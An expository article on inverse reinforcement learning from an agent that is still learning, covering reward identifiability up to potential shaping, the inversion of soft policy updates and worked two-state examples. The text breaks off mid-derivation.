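# How much successive policy updates reveal about an unchanging reward

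## What is being inferred when we watch a learner?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much total reward as it can. A designer supplies the reward, a number for each action in each situation. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes inverse reinforcement learning as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or its observed behaviour. The uses listed in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) include labour economists recovering workers' preferences from the job offers they accept, and engineers extracting a reward from the flights of expert helicopter pilots.

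In most work on inferring rewards from behavior, the observer sees an agent that has finished learning. Less commonly, the observer watches the agent while it is still improving. This agent, called the learner or, in some papers, the demonstrator, pursues one fixed reward and changes its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, step by step. The observer sees the policies or the actions but never the rewards, and tries to infer which reward would explain the changes.

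When Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning to AI researchers in 1998, he asked whether one could determine the reward "by observation during, rather than after, learning". Guo, Agrawal and colleagues quote this passage in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (2022) and explain the intuition that when a learner abandons a bad policy may reveal something about how bad that policy was. In 2000, Russell and Andrew Ng considered "observed, optimal behavior" in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and optimality became the standard assumption.

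Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) named this setting and stated it formally in *Learning from a Learner*. In their example, Bob, a French visitor, watches his Japanese friend Alice learn a traditional board game by playing against her grandfather. Bob doesn't speak Japanese, so nobody can explain the rules to him. He has to deduce what counts as winning only from how Alice's play changes over a few games, and the question is whether he can do so and then play better than both of them. Formally, the observer assumes that some reward motivates the learner and that the learner improves with respect to that reward while being watched. Jacq and colleagues argue that such data can be richer than a perfect demonstration because a learner makes mistakes and then corrects them, which shows what to avoid as well as what to do.

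### The task and the learner

Researchers usually model the task as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s'|s,a) for reaching state s' after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action.

A very small task with all of these parts has two states, X and Y, and two actions, stay and switch, which always do what their names suggest. Staying in Y gives a reward of 1. Staying in X or switching in either direction gives 0.

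A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less. The first reward counts in full, the second is multiplied by γ, the third by γ², and so on. With γ = 0.5, an agent that starts in Y and stays there forever has a return of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. An agent that starts in X, switches at once and then stays in Y has a return of 0 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 1.

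Most learning rules work with a finer quantity, the action value Q(s,a), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the current policy. The state value V(s) is the average of the action values in that state, weighted by the policy's probabilities. The advantage of an action, Q(s,a) − V(s), is how much better the action is than what the policy does on average in that state.

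Suppose the learner begins with a uniform policy and tosses a fair coin at every step. Its state values then satisfy two equations,

V(X) = ½ · γV(X) + ½ · γV(Y)

V(Y) = ½ · (1 + γV(Y)) + ½ · γV(X)

with the solution V(X) = 0.25 and V(Y) = 0.75. Switching out of X has an action value of γV(Y) = 0.375 and so an advantage of 0.125. Staying in Y has an action value of 1.375 and an advantage of 0.625. These numbers, like all the others for the two-state task, are calculations made for illustration and come from no published source.

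The simplest way to improve is to move all probability in each state onto the action with the highest action value. Starting from the uniform policy, a single greedy step of this kind reaches the best policy, which is to switch in X and stay in Y. An observer would learn which action is better in each state, but not by how much. Jacq and colleagues point out that greedy steps are also a poor model of real learners, because a greedy learner generally ends up with a deterministic policy, while real learners keep trying alternatives.

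Entropy regularisation solves this problem by giving the learner a bonus for randomness at every step, in addition to the reward. The bonus is α times the entropy of the learner's policy in the current state, where α is called the temperature. The entropy is −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s), which is zero for a policy that always picks the same action and ln 2, about 0.69, for an even choice between two. For a single choice among options with payoffs x(a), the probabilities that maximise expected payoff plus this bonus are proportional to exp(x(a)/α). Kang proves this for α = 1, and the general case follows by rescaling. With payoffs of 1 and 0, the learner picks the better option 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, and more than 99.99 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.1. The probabilities therefore depend on the margin between the two payoffs, so an observer can learn about that margin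 from them.

Applying the same formula in each state gives a complete learning rule called soft policy iteration. The learner computes the action values Q of its current policy, including future entropy bonuses, then adopts a new policy proportional to exp(Q/α). It repeats these steps until the policy converges.

Economists derived the same choice probabilities from a different model. In their dynamic discrete choice models, the agent always takes the option that is best for it at that moment, but each option's payoff includes a random shock that only the agent can see. Kang shows that if the shocks follow a suitably scaled Gumbel distribution with mean zero, the two models generate identical behaviour, so a researcher could not distinguish them using any record of states and actions. Using the word "reward" here therefore does not imply that the agent deliberately randomises.

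### Rewards that explain the same behaviour

Several rewards may fit everything an observer sees, however long the observation lasts. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats a source of data as a function that maps a reward to what the observer would see, given unlimited data. Rewards for which the function gives the same output form a reward class, the set of all rewards that explain the observed behaviour equally well under an assumed model of the learner. If the members of a class differ only by changes of some type, the reward is identifiable up to changes of that type.

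No inference method can narrow the reward class without further assumptions or another kind of data. A small sample or a poor algorithm can make the result worse, and a wrong model of the learner can lead to the wrong class altogether. Whether a large class is a problem depends on the purpose. Someone who only wants a good policy for the same task loses nothing if every reward in the class has the same best policies.

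Skalse and colleagues also prove that anything computed from an object leaves the reward at least as ambiguous as the object itself does. The full sequence of policies includes the final one, so the reward class for the sequence can't be larger than the class for the final policy alone. The two classes could be equally large, in which case watching the learner improve would reveal nothing more about the reward than seeing its final policy.

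One kind of change to the reward recurs throughout the subject. Choose any function f that assigns a number to each state, and replace r by

r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + f(s) − γE[f(s')],

where E[f(s')] is the expected value of f at the next state. This is potential shaping. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proposed it in 1999 as a way of giving a learner extra hints without misleading it. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* they proved that it preserves the optimal policy, as does multiplying the reward by a positive constant, and that any other change may fail to do so unless one assumes more about the task.

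The reason is a sum that collapses. Take a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up only the extra terms, each with its discount:

[f(s₀) − γf(s₁)] + γ[f(s₁) − γf(s₂)] + γ²[f(s₂) − γf(s₃)] + …

The −γf(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the γf(s₁) from the second, the −γ²f(s₂) in the second cancels the γ²f(s₂) from the third, and so on. After n steps, only f(s₀) − γⁿf(sₙ) remains. Since γ is below 1 and f takes finitely many values, the last term goes to zero as n grows, which leaves f(s₀). If transitions are random, the same cancellation holds on average.

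Shaping therefore adds f(s₀) to the return of every policy that starts in s₀, so the differences in return between those policies stay the same. Action values and state values in a state s both rise by f(s), so the advantage, which is their difference, does not change. Jacq and colleagues prove that, with entropy bonuses included, shaping still shifts every action value in a state by the same amount and leaves the next policy under soft policy iteration unchanged. A learner whose updates depend only on how the exact action values compare within each state will go through the same sequence of policies under r and r', so observers can't tell which reward it is pursuing, however many updates they watch.

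The condition about exact action values matters because many practical learners never compute the action values of their current policy. They start from an initial guess and correct it a little after each new experience. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that such a learner, given shaping rewards, makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts from guesses set by the potential function. Shaping can therefore affect the learner's early behaviour, but an observer who does not know the initial guesses still cannot tell a shaped reward from an optimistic start.

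### What is learnable in the two-state task

The two-state task has four reward numbers, one for each pair of state and action. Shaping has two free choices, f(X) and f(Y). That leaves two quantities which shaping cannot alter:

I_X = r(X,switch) − [r(X,stay) − γr(Y,stay)]/(1 − γ)

I_Y = r(Y,switch) − [r(Y,stay) − γr(X,stay)]/(1 − γ)

I_X is the return from switching from X to Y and staying there for ever, minus the return from staying in X for ever. With the true rewards, that is 1 − 0, so I_X = 1. Similarly, I_Y is the return from switching from Y to X and staying there, minus the return from staying in Y, which gives 0 − 2 = −2. The two returns in each comparison start from the same state, so shaping adds the same amount to both and leaves their difference unchanged.

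The two numbers also determine the reward up to shaping. For any reward in this task, shaping with f(X) = −r(X,stay)/(1 − γ) and f(Y) = −r(Y,stay)/(1 − γ) makes both rewards for staying zero. The rewards for switching then equal I_X and I_Y. Two rewards with the same I_X and I_Y therefore reduce to the same form, so each is a shaped version of the other.

For the true reward the recipe gives f(X) = 0 and f(Y) = −2. Here are both rewards under the uniform policy, without entropy bonuses:

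| State and action | True reward | Action value | Advantage | Shaped reward | Action value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, stay | 0 | 0.125 | −0.125 | 0 | 0.125 | −0.125 |
| X, switch | 0 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Y, stay | 1 | 1.375 | 0.625 | 0 | −0.625 | 0.625 |
| Y, switch | 0 | 0.125 | −0.625 | −2 | −1.875 | −0.625 |

The true reward gives a bonus for every step spent in Y. The shaped reward gives nothing for being in Y, but adds 1 for each move into Y and subtracts 2 for each move out. The advantages agree in every row, so a soft policy learner would behave identically under either reward, although most people would call them different goals. (Entropy bonuses would add the same 0.69 to all eight action values in the table, leaving the advantages unchanged.) A more familiar case is adding a constant to every reward. Setting f to 2 in both states raises each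 of the four rewards by exactly 1 without changing the learner's behavior, so an observer cannot tell whether the learner's rewards are positive or negative overall.

Doubling the true reward gives I_X = 2 and I_Y = −4, which puts it in a different class. But if the reward and the temperature α both double, the learner's whole objective doubles and its behaviour stays the same, so the observer can determine the scale of the reward only by knowing α. In the two-state task, the observer knows that α = 1, that γ = 0.5 and that the first policy is uniform, and has to infer the pair (I_X, I_Y) = (1, −2).

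The same count works for any finite task. With S states and A actions, there are S × A rewards, and shaping has S degrees of freedom, which leaves S × (A − 1) learnable numbers. A policy also has S × (A − 1) free probabilities, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. So a single exactly known update might be enough to determine all the learnable numbers, and Jacq and colleagues prove that it is enough for soft policy iteration.

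### What the observer gets to see

How close an observer can come to those numbers depends on the form in which the learner's behaviour arrives.

In the most favorable case, the observer knows the exact policy π(a|s) for every state and action, before and after each update, as someone with a copy of the learner's program at every stage would. Most identifiability theorems assume this, and they usually assume the observer also knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the temperature.

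More often the observer has sampled trajectories, which are records of the states the learner visited and the actions it took there. Jacq and colleagues study a version with one batch of records for each policy, in which the observer knows where each batch begins and ends. The observer estimates each policy from its batch, which introduces sampling error, and then reasons from the estimates. Some states may also never appear in the records. Skalse and colleagues show that even unlimited trajectories from an entropy-regularised agent do not constrain the reward at transitions the agent cannot reach from its starting states. This problem does not arise in the two-state task, because a learner that gives both actions some probability keeps visiting both states.

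Jacq and colleagues note that inferring a learner's reward is harder when its policy changes after every action. Partly for this reason, they trained the learner in their simulated-robot experiments with proximal policy optimisation, a widely used algorithm that keeps the policy fixed while the learner gathers experience.

An observer who sees only the ordered actions from a single run faces that harder situation. Guo and colleagues study it for bandit learners, whose task has only one state. The learner may have revised its policy between any two actions, so the observer has no batch from which to estimate any policy, and the rewards that prompted the revisions are missing from the record. The observer instead has to know the learner's algorithm and work out which rewards would have led it to make these choices at these times.

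## What does a single converged policy reveal about the reward?

An observer who arrives after learning ends sees only one policy. What the observer can infer from it depends on why the learner stopped changing. The learner may have reached the highest possible return, or the best balance between return and randomness. It may also have been limited to a narrow family of policies and found one that no small adjustment could improve.

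### When the policy maximises return

Suppose the learner receives no entropy bonus and has reached a hard-optimal policy, meaning one with the highest possible return from every state. In the two-state task, this policy switches in X and stays in Y. A policy is hard-optimal exactly when no action has a positive advantage over it, so the observer gets one inequality for each action the learner doesn't take.

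*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterised the rewards that satisfy these inequalities. The best-known version of the condition is for rewards R(s) that depend only on the state. The derivation in Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, starts from the fact that R(s) is then the same for every action in s, so actions differ only in where they lead. Write P_π for the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, and P_a for the matrix when the learner takes action a in every state. The policy is optimal if its own next states are worth at least as much, on average, as those of any other action, or P_π V ≥ P_a V in every state. The values themselves satisfy V = R + γP_π V, so V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. Substituting this gives the Ng and Russell condition:

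(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every action a.

In the two-state task, all of this reduces to R(Y) ≥ R(X). *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) describes the same ambiguity with an agent that moves from location A to location B, which may like B or dislike A.

Rewards that depend on the action as well leave more room. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, studied the set of all rewards that make an observed policy optimal, which researchers now call the feasible reward set. (The idea was already implicit in Ng and Russell's work, according to *Reward Compatibility* (2025).) Every member of the set has the form

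r(s,a) = V(s) − γE[V(s')] − c(s,a).

Here V can be any function of the state, and c(s,a) is the loss from taking action a once and then returning to the policy. This loss is zero for actions the policy takes and zero or more for actions it never takes.

For a deterministic policy, V has S free numbers and c has S × (A − 1), one for each unused action in each state. The total is S × A, the same as the number of values in the reward. So the observed policy only excludes rewards that would make some c negative, and doesn't exactly determine any reward value or combination of values.

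For the two-state task, the inequalities are I_X ≥ 0 and I_Y ≤ −½I_X. The second is easiest to understand in the form where both rewards for staying are zero. A learner that leaves Y and comes straight back earns I_Y + ½I_X, and if that were positive, it would do better to keep making the trip. The true pair (1, −2) satisfies both conditions, but so do (0.001, −50) and (1000, −501). In the true task, staying in X for one step reduces the learner's return by 0.5, and leaving Y reduces it by 1.5. The observer learns only that neither action would increase the return.

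A reward class defined by inequalities like these is a cone: multiplying any member by a positive number gives another member, so an observer cannot recover the reward's scale. The zero reward is also a member, because every policy is optimal under it. An observer can exclude it by assuming that the learner takes every optimal action with positive probability, so that any action the learner never takes must be strictly worse. Skalse and colleagues analyse this case. Rewards arbitrarily close to zero still remain in the class.

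The inequalities can seem looser than they are. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, remark in passing that one could give the observed action in each state any positive reward and all other actions zero. This works if the positive reward is the same in every state, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose switching in X has reward 10, staying in Y has reward 1, and the other two actions have reward 0. Staying in Y forever is worth 2, while alternating between Y and X is worth about 6.7, so a learner with this reward would not stay in Y.

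The exact probabilities in a hard-optimal policy carry no information about the reward. A hard-optimal agent takes an action with nonzero probability only if that action is optimal, as Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) point out in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If the learner in Y sometimes stayed and sometimes switched, the observer could conclude that the two actions were exactly equal in value, whether the split was 50–50 or 99–1.

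The same paper shows that narrowing the set of candidate rewards can make the inference more sensitive to errors in the transition probabilities. A small error changes the feasible set only a little when rewards are bounded but otherwise unrestricted, but it can change the set a lot when rewards depend only on the state. In one example, the agent's chosen action makes a good outcome more likely by a small margin proportional to ε. However small ε is, an error of that size in the estimated probabilities can reverse which outcome the action appears to make more likely, so the observer infers the opposite preference.

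Many rewards can fit the same policy, a problem Ng and Russell called "degeneracy". They proposed choosing the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives. This gives a single answer, but the rule, rather than the observed behaviour, determines which of the fitting rewards is chosen.

### When the policy balances return and randomness

A learner with an entropy bonus gives much more away, because it takes worse actions less often in proportion to how much worse they are. Suppose it has converged to the policy that maximises return plus entropy bonuses, which researchers call soft-optimal. Let Q and V be its action values and state values, with future bonuses included. The value of a state is then

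V(s) = α ln Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α),

where the sum runs over the actions, and the policy is

π(a|s) = exp([Q(s,a) − V(s)]/α).

Taking logarithms gives α ln π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). The action value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s')]. Substituting this and rearranging gives

r(s,a) = α ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')].

The observer knows the first term on the right but not V, and every choice of V is consistent with the policy. For any function v of the state, we can define a reward by putting v in place of V in the last equation. The action values based on v are then α ln π(a|s) + v(s). Inserting them in the formula for the state value gives v(s) + α ln Σ π(a|s), which equals v(s) because the probabilities sum to 1. So v satisfies the equation that defines the optimal values for this reward. Kang proves that the equation has only one solution,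 so v is the true value function for the new reward, and π is its soft-optimal policy.

The main theorem of Cao and colleagues is that, for any policy that gives every action some probability, any discount factor below 1 and any function v, exactly one reward has that policy as its soft optimum and v as its value function. Subtracting the reward formulas for two choices of v leaves f(s) − γE[f(s')], where f is the difference between the two value functions. Two rewards therefore have the same soft-optimal policy if and only if one is a shaped version of the other. Kang credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with proving this for dynamic discrete choice models in 2002.

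One free number therefore remains for each state, the same freedom that shaping allows. In the hard-optimal case, the term −c(s,a) in the feasible reward set could be zero or any negative number when the action was unused. Here α ln π(a|s) replaces that term, and the observer can calculate it.

In the two-state task with α = 1, the converged learner has log-odds of about 0.348 for switching in X and 1.348 for staying in Y. (The log-odds of an action are the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the alternative.) The table gives the full policy and two of the rewards that would produce it.

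| State and action | Probability | Reward if v = 0 | Reward if v(X) = 1.76, v(Y) = 2.46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, stay | 0.414 | −0.882 | 0 |
| X, switch | 0.586 | −0.534 | 0 |
| Y, stay | 0.794 | −0.231 | 1 |
| Y, switch | 0.206 | −1.579 | 0 |

The last column is the true reward, which an observer would obtain only by happening to guess the true values. But the column for v = 0 is enough to find the two quantities that shaping can't alter:

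I_X ≈ −0.534 − [−0.882 + 0.5 × 0.231]/0.5 ≈ 1

I_Y ≈ −1.579 − [−0.231 + 0.5 × 0.882]/0.5 ≈ −2

Both match the true reward. Shaping also leaves every exact soft policy update unchanged, so observing those updates couldn't narrow this reward class further.

The reward in the v = 0 column is α times the logarithm of the policy. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) uses the fact that such a reward gives every state a value of zero. On average, the reward and the entropy bonus cancel at each step, so the learner has no reason to prefer one future state to another. The observer therefore can't distinguish a learner that goes to Y for the payoffs there from one that responds only to the immediate payoff of each move. Cao and colleagues note that many methods of inverse reinforcement learning tacitly assume the second, short-sighted kind of agent.

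Economists usually choose one member of the class by fixing the reward of one action in each state. Kang's example is a well-known study of when to replace bus engines, in which the model includes the cost of a new engine and only the other payoffs are unknown. This identifies the true reward if the cost is known, but if the cost is only a convention, the result may be a shaped version of the true reward, like the two-state task's reward that assigns zero to staying.

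#### The discount factor and the model of the learner

So far the observer has known the discount factor. The theorem holds for every γ from 0 up to but not including 1, so the policy alone can't show that an assumed value is wrong. Each value simply leads to a different reward class. Here are the classes for the same two-state policy, with α = 1 throughout:

| Assumed γ | I_X | I_Y |
|---|---|---|
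| 0 | 0.35 | −1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | −2.00 |
| 0.9 | 6.21 | −7.21 |

With γ = 0, the learner's preference for switching in X has to come entirely from the immediate reward. With a larger γ, some of it comes from what happens after the move, and the observer has to divide the credit differently. One combination is the same in every row. I_X and I_Y always sum to −1, because their sum equals the rewards for switching in X and Y minus the rewards for staying in X and Y, and the discount factor cancels out. An observer who didn't know γ could still learn this one number. (Cao and colleagues show that seeing soft-optimal policies for the same reward under two known discount factors, or in two different environments, can often identify the reward up to a constant.)

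A mistaken model of the learner's randomness also leads to the wrong class. Some researchers assume a Boltzmann-rational agent, which chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(A/α), where A is the advantage over the hard-optimal policy. Such an agent chooses randomly but values its actions as though it would act optimally afterwards. Skalse and colleagues prove that this policy, too, determines a reward r(s,a) up to shaping, but the same policy gives a different class under each model. An observer who took the soft-optimal learner in the two-state task for a Boltzmann-rational one would infer (0.70, −1.70) instead of (1, −2), and could not detect the error from the policy.

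#### A learner with a deadline

One converged policy can reveal more about the reward when the task ends after a fixed number of steps. The best action then depends on how many steps remain, so the policy has a separate set of action probabilities for each step. Cao and colleagues prove that these probabilities can identify an unchanging reward up to a single constant if the observer knows the reward at the end of the task and the actions lead to sufficiently varied paths through the states.

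A two-step version of the two-state task, with no extra reward at the end, shows why. On the last step the learner has no future to consider, so its log-odds, 0 for switching in X and 1 for staying in Y, equal the differences between the immediate rewards in each state. On the step before, its log-odds for switching in X are about 0.31, which is half the difference in value between being in Y and being in X with one step left. The endless task never provides this comparison between states. With it, the observer can determine all four rewards up to a single constant added to each.

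The argument holds only if the reward stays the same from one step to the next. Shehab and colleagues study rewards that may change over time. In that setting, the observer can again identify the reward only up to one free number for each state, now at every time step.

### When no small adjustment would help

The first two kinds of learner could choose any action probabilities in each state, but many learners can't. For instance, a robot's controller may have a few adjustable parameters that affect its behaviour in thousands of situations at once. A common way to train such a learner is gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves the parameters in the direction that increases the return fastest. It stops at a stationary point, where the gradient is zero.

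Let θ stand for the parameters and n(s,a;θ) for the expected number of times the learner takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. The return is then

J(θ) = Σ n(s,a;θ) r(s,a),

where the sum runs over all pairs of state and action. Only n depends on θ. A stationary point with k parameters therefore gives the observer k equations, one for each parameter θ_i:

Σ [∂n(s,a;θ)/∂θ_i] r(s,a) = 0.

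An observer who knows the policy family, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the starting state can calculate every coefficient. Because each equation is linear in the reward and has zero on the right-hand side, every multiple of a solution r is also a solution, including zero and the negative multiples. The reward still has at least S × A − k free parameters.

For a small example, suppose the learner in the two-state task can't tell X from Y. It always starts in X and has one parameter p, the probability of switching, which it has to use in both states. Without an entropy bonus, its return works out as

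J(p) = 2p(1 − p)/(1 + 2p).

This is zero when p = 0, because the learner never reaches Y, and when p = 1, because it never stays there. It is largest at p = (√3 − 1)/2, or about 0.366.

The observer sees this probability but not the reward. For a general reward, the return is a constant plus

[2p(1 + p)I_X + 2p²I_Y]/(1 + 2p).

Setting its derivative to zero at p = 0.366 gives I_Y = −2I_X. The observer has recovered the exact ratio of the two quantities but learned nothing about their size. The pairs (1, −2), (10, −20) and (0, 0) all satisfy the equation. So does (−1, 2), for which the same p gives the lowest return available to this learner instead of the highest.

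Adding an entropy bonus would make the scale of the reward recoverable. The gradient of the bonus doesn't depend on the reward, so the equations would no longer have zero on one side, and they would no longer hold if the reward were doubled without doubling α.

The ratio makes up so much of the answer here only because the task is tiny. In a task with 1,000 states and 4 actions, there are 3,000 numbers that shaping can't alter, and a controller with 50 parameters would give at most 50 equations. Observers usually reduce the number of unknowns by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features. The equations then constrain the weights, and enough independent equations determine them up to scale. In 2016, Pirotta and Restelli used this idea in a method of inverse reinforcement learning that looks for weights that make the gradient at the observed policy as small as possible.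 Any such search has to fix the size of the weights beforehand, because setting them all to zero also satisfies the equations.

Misreading the learner's limits can be worse than losing the reward's scale, because it can reverse the inferred preference. The learner that can't tell the states apart stays in X 63 per cent of the time, although a learner with the true reward and full control would leave at once. An observer who assumed its policy was soft-optimal with α = 1 would infer (−0.55, −0.55) and conclude that the learner preferred X to Y when it started in X, when in fact it preferred Y to X.

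The endpoint alone also doesn't show how the learner reached it. If the observer knew that p had risen to 0.366 from a lower value, it could rule out the zero reward, under which p would never have moved, and the pair (−1, 2), under which p would have moved away from 0.366.

The table lists the three reward classes. In all three rows, the observer is assumed to know γ and the transition probabilities. In the second row, the observer also knows α. In the third, the observer also knows the policy family and starting state, and there is no entropy bonus.

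| Converged policy | Condition on the reward | Free numbers left, out of S × A | Two-state task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-optimal and deterministic | No action has a positive advantage | S × A, confined to a cone | I_X ≥ 0 and I_Y ≤ −½I_X |
| Soft-optimal | r(s,a) = α ln π(a\|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')] for some v | S | I_X = 1 and I_Y = −2 |
| Stationary, with k parameters | The k components of the gradient are zero | At least S × A − k | I_Y = −2I_X |

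## What do soft policy updates reveal?

Soft policy iteration converges to the soft-optimal policy, and an observer can recover the reward up to shaping from that policy alone. Before convergence, the observer needs two consecutive policies, but both can be poor. Jacq and colleagues proved this by inverting the update rule.

### Inverting one update

Call the policy before the update π₁ and the policy after it π₂. If Q(s,a) is the action value of π₁, including future entropy bonuses, soft policy iteration gives

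π₂(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/α) / Z(s),

where Z(s) is the sum of exp(Q(s,a)/α) over the actions and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and multiplying by α gives

α ln π₂(a|s) = Q(s,a) − α ln Z(s).

The observer can calculate the left-hand side, which differs from the learner's action value by α ln Z(s). The observer doesn't know this term, but it is the same for every action in the state.

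The remaining task is to get from action values to rewards. An action value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of following π₁ afterwards, so

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[Q(s',a') − α ln π₁(a'|s')],

where s' is the next state and a' is an action drawn from π₁ in that state. On average, the term −α ln π₁(a'|s') is the entropy bonus there.

This equation works for any table of numbers, not only for the true action values. Whatever we put in place of Q, the result is the one reward for which those numbers are the action values of π₁. If we put in Q(s,a) + f(s), the result is r(s,a) + f(s) − γE[f(s')], which is the true reward with shaping added. Since α ln π₂ has the form Q + f, with f = −α ln Z, putting it into the equation must give a shaped version of the true reward:

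r̄(s,a) = α ln π₂(a|s) − γE[α ln π₂(a'|s') − α ln π₁(a'|s')].

The average of ln π₁ − ln π₂ over actions drawn from π₁ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written KL(π₁‖π₂). It is zero when the two policies agree in a state and positive when they don't. With this notation the formula becomes

r̄(s,a) = α ln π₂(a|s) + αγE[KL(π₁‖π₂) at s'].

This is the inversion theorem of Jacq and colleagues. (Their published proof leaves out the division by α at one step, but the theorem as they state it is correct for any temperature.)

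One exact update identifies the reward up to shaping. If a second reward also turns π₁ into π₂, its action values for π₁ can differ from the true ones only by a constant in each state, because any other difference would change the new probabilities. By the equation for r, the second reward is then a shaped version of the true one.

In the two-state task, the learner starts with a fair coin in both states. Its first update gives log-odds of 0.25 for switching in X and 1.25 for staying in Y. The divergence between the old and new policies is 0.008 in X and 0.184 in Y. With α = 1 and γ = 0.5, the formula gives these rewards:

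| State and action | Probability under π₂ | ln π₂ | γ × KL at next state | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, stay | 0.438 | −0.826 | 0.004 | −0.822 |
| X, switch | 0.562 | −0.576 | 0.092 | −0.484 |
| Y, stay | 0.777 | −0.252 | 0.092 | −0.160 |
| Y, switch | 0.223 | −1.502 | 0.004 | −1.498 |

The true rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 0, and none of the recovered numbers matches. But the two quantities that shaping can't alter come out right:

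I_X = −0.484 − [−0.822 + 0.5 × 0.160]/0.5 ≈ 1

I_Y = −1.498 − [−0.160 + 0.5 × 0.822]/0.5 ≈ −2

### Why the formula needs the KL term

The divergence measures how much the learner still had to gain when it computed its action values. If the learner chose one action with π₂ in a state and followed π₁ from then on, its expected return from that state, including entropy bonuses, would rise by exactly α times the divergence there. In Y, choosing every action by coin toss gives an expected return of 2.136, and using π₂ for the first step raises it to 2.320, a gain of 0.184. In X, the same change adds only 0.008 because π₂ is still close to a coin toss there.

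Once a learner has converged, further updates don't improve its policy, so the divergence is zero in every state and the formula reduces to α ln π. This is one of the rewards in the class for the converged policy.

An observer who mistook π₂ for a converged policy would leave out the KL term and infer I_X ≈ 0.82 and I_Y ≈ −1.82. The learner's preference for switching in X was weak because it computed its action values as if it would keep choosing uniformly at random after reaching Y. The observer would assume that the learner already expected to act well in Y, and would therefore attribute the weak preference to a smaller reward.

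The error depends on how unevenly the learner has progressed across states. If the divergence were the same in every state, leaving it out would lower every reward by the same constant, which is harmless. In this example, both quantities are wrong by 0.176, the difference between the divergences in Y and X.

Mistakes of this kind shrink as learning continues. *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* (2024) uses the fact that soft policy iteration converges linearly, meaning the remaining error shrinks by at least a fixed factor with each update. In the two-state task, it shrinks so fast that an observer who treated the next policy, π₃, as converged would get both quantities right to within 0.001.

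*Multi-Agent Learning from Learners* (Caliskan, Chini and Maghsudi, 2023) extended the theorem to several agents that learn at the same time, such as self-driving cars from different companies on the same road. Each agent evaluates its policy while the others hold theirs fixed, so the observer can treat the other agents as part of the environment and apply the same formula. The formula gives the learner's reward averaged over the other agents' actions, again up to shaping.

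When all the agents update at once, an agent's new policy may be worse than its old one because the others have changed too. Caliskan and colleagues point out that this doesn't harm the inference. The observer needs to know how the learner computes its next policy, not whether that policy is an improvement.

They also prove that small errors in the predicted policy imply small errors in the estimated reward. If the observer uses an estimated reward to predict π₂, and every predicted log-probability is within δ of the true one, then the estimate is within δα(1 + γ) of some shaped version of the true reward. The factor 1 + γ appears because the equation for r contains the action values twice, once directly and once multiplied by γ. In the two-state task, an estimate that predicts log-probabilities to within 0.01 is within 0.015 of a shaped version of the true reward.

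### Why later updates don't narrow the class

Any two rewards consistent with the first update differ only by shaping, which doesn't change any soft update. An observer who knows P, γ and α therefore can't rule out any more rewards by watching later exact updates.

For tasks with a fixed number of steps, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the shaping terms are exactly the rewards whose advantage, without entropy bonuses, is zero for every action under every policy. Such a term therefore gives the learner no reason to prefer one action to another in any state, whatever its current policy.

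The recovered rewards do change from one update to the next, which can make it look as though each update contributes something new. Jacq and colleagues describe the shaping as "specific to the improvement". Here is what the formula gives for the first two updates in the two-state task, and for the converged policy:

| | First update | Second update | Converged policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for X, stay | −0.822 | −0.882 | −0.882 |
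| Reward for X, switch | −0.484 | −0.534 | −0.534 |
| Reward for Y, stay | −0.160 | −0.230 | −0.231 |
| Reward for Y, switch | −1.498 | −1.579 | −1.579 |
| Shaping function in X | −1.644 | −1.764 | −1.765 |
| Shaping function in Y | −2.320 | −2.461 | −2.462 |
| I_X and I_Y | 1 and −2 | 1 and −2 | 1 and −2 |

Each column is the true reward plus a different shaping term. The observer doesn't know the shaping function for any column, and it could be any function in all three, so the same set of rewards is possible for each column. An observer who combines several updates has to allow a separate shaping function for each, as Jacq and colleagues and Caliskan and colleagues both do. Otherwise the first two columns would seem to give conflicting rewards for staying in X.

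It is also possible to predict the third policy directly from the first two, without computing a reward at all. The following derivation is a calculation, not a published theorem. Using π₂ for one step gains α times the divergence in the current state. Using it at every step collects this gain in each state along the way. Let W(s) be the expected discounted sum of the divergences KL(π₁‖π₂) along a run that starts in s and follows π₂. The value of state s then rises by αW(s) when the learner switches from π₁ to π₂, and the value of each action rises by αγE[W(s')]. Dividing by α gives

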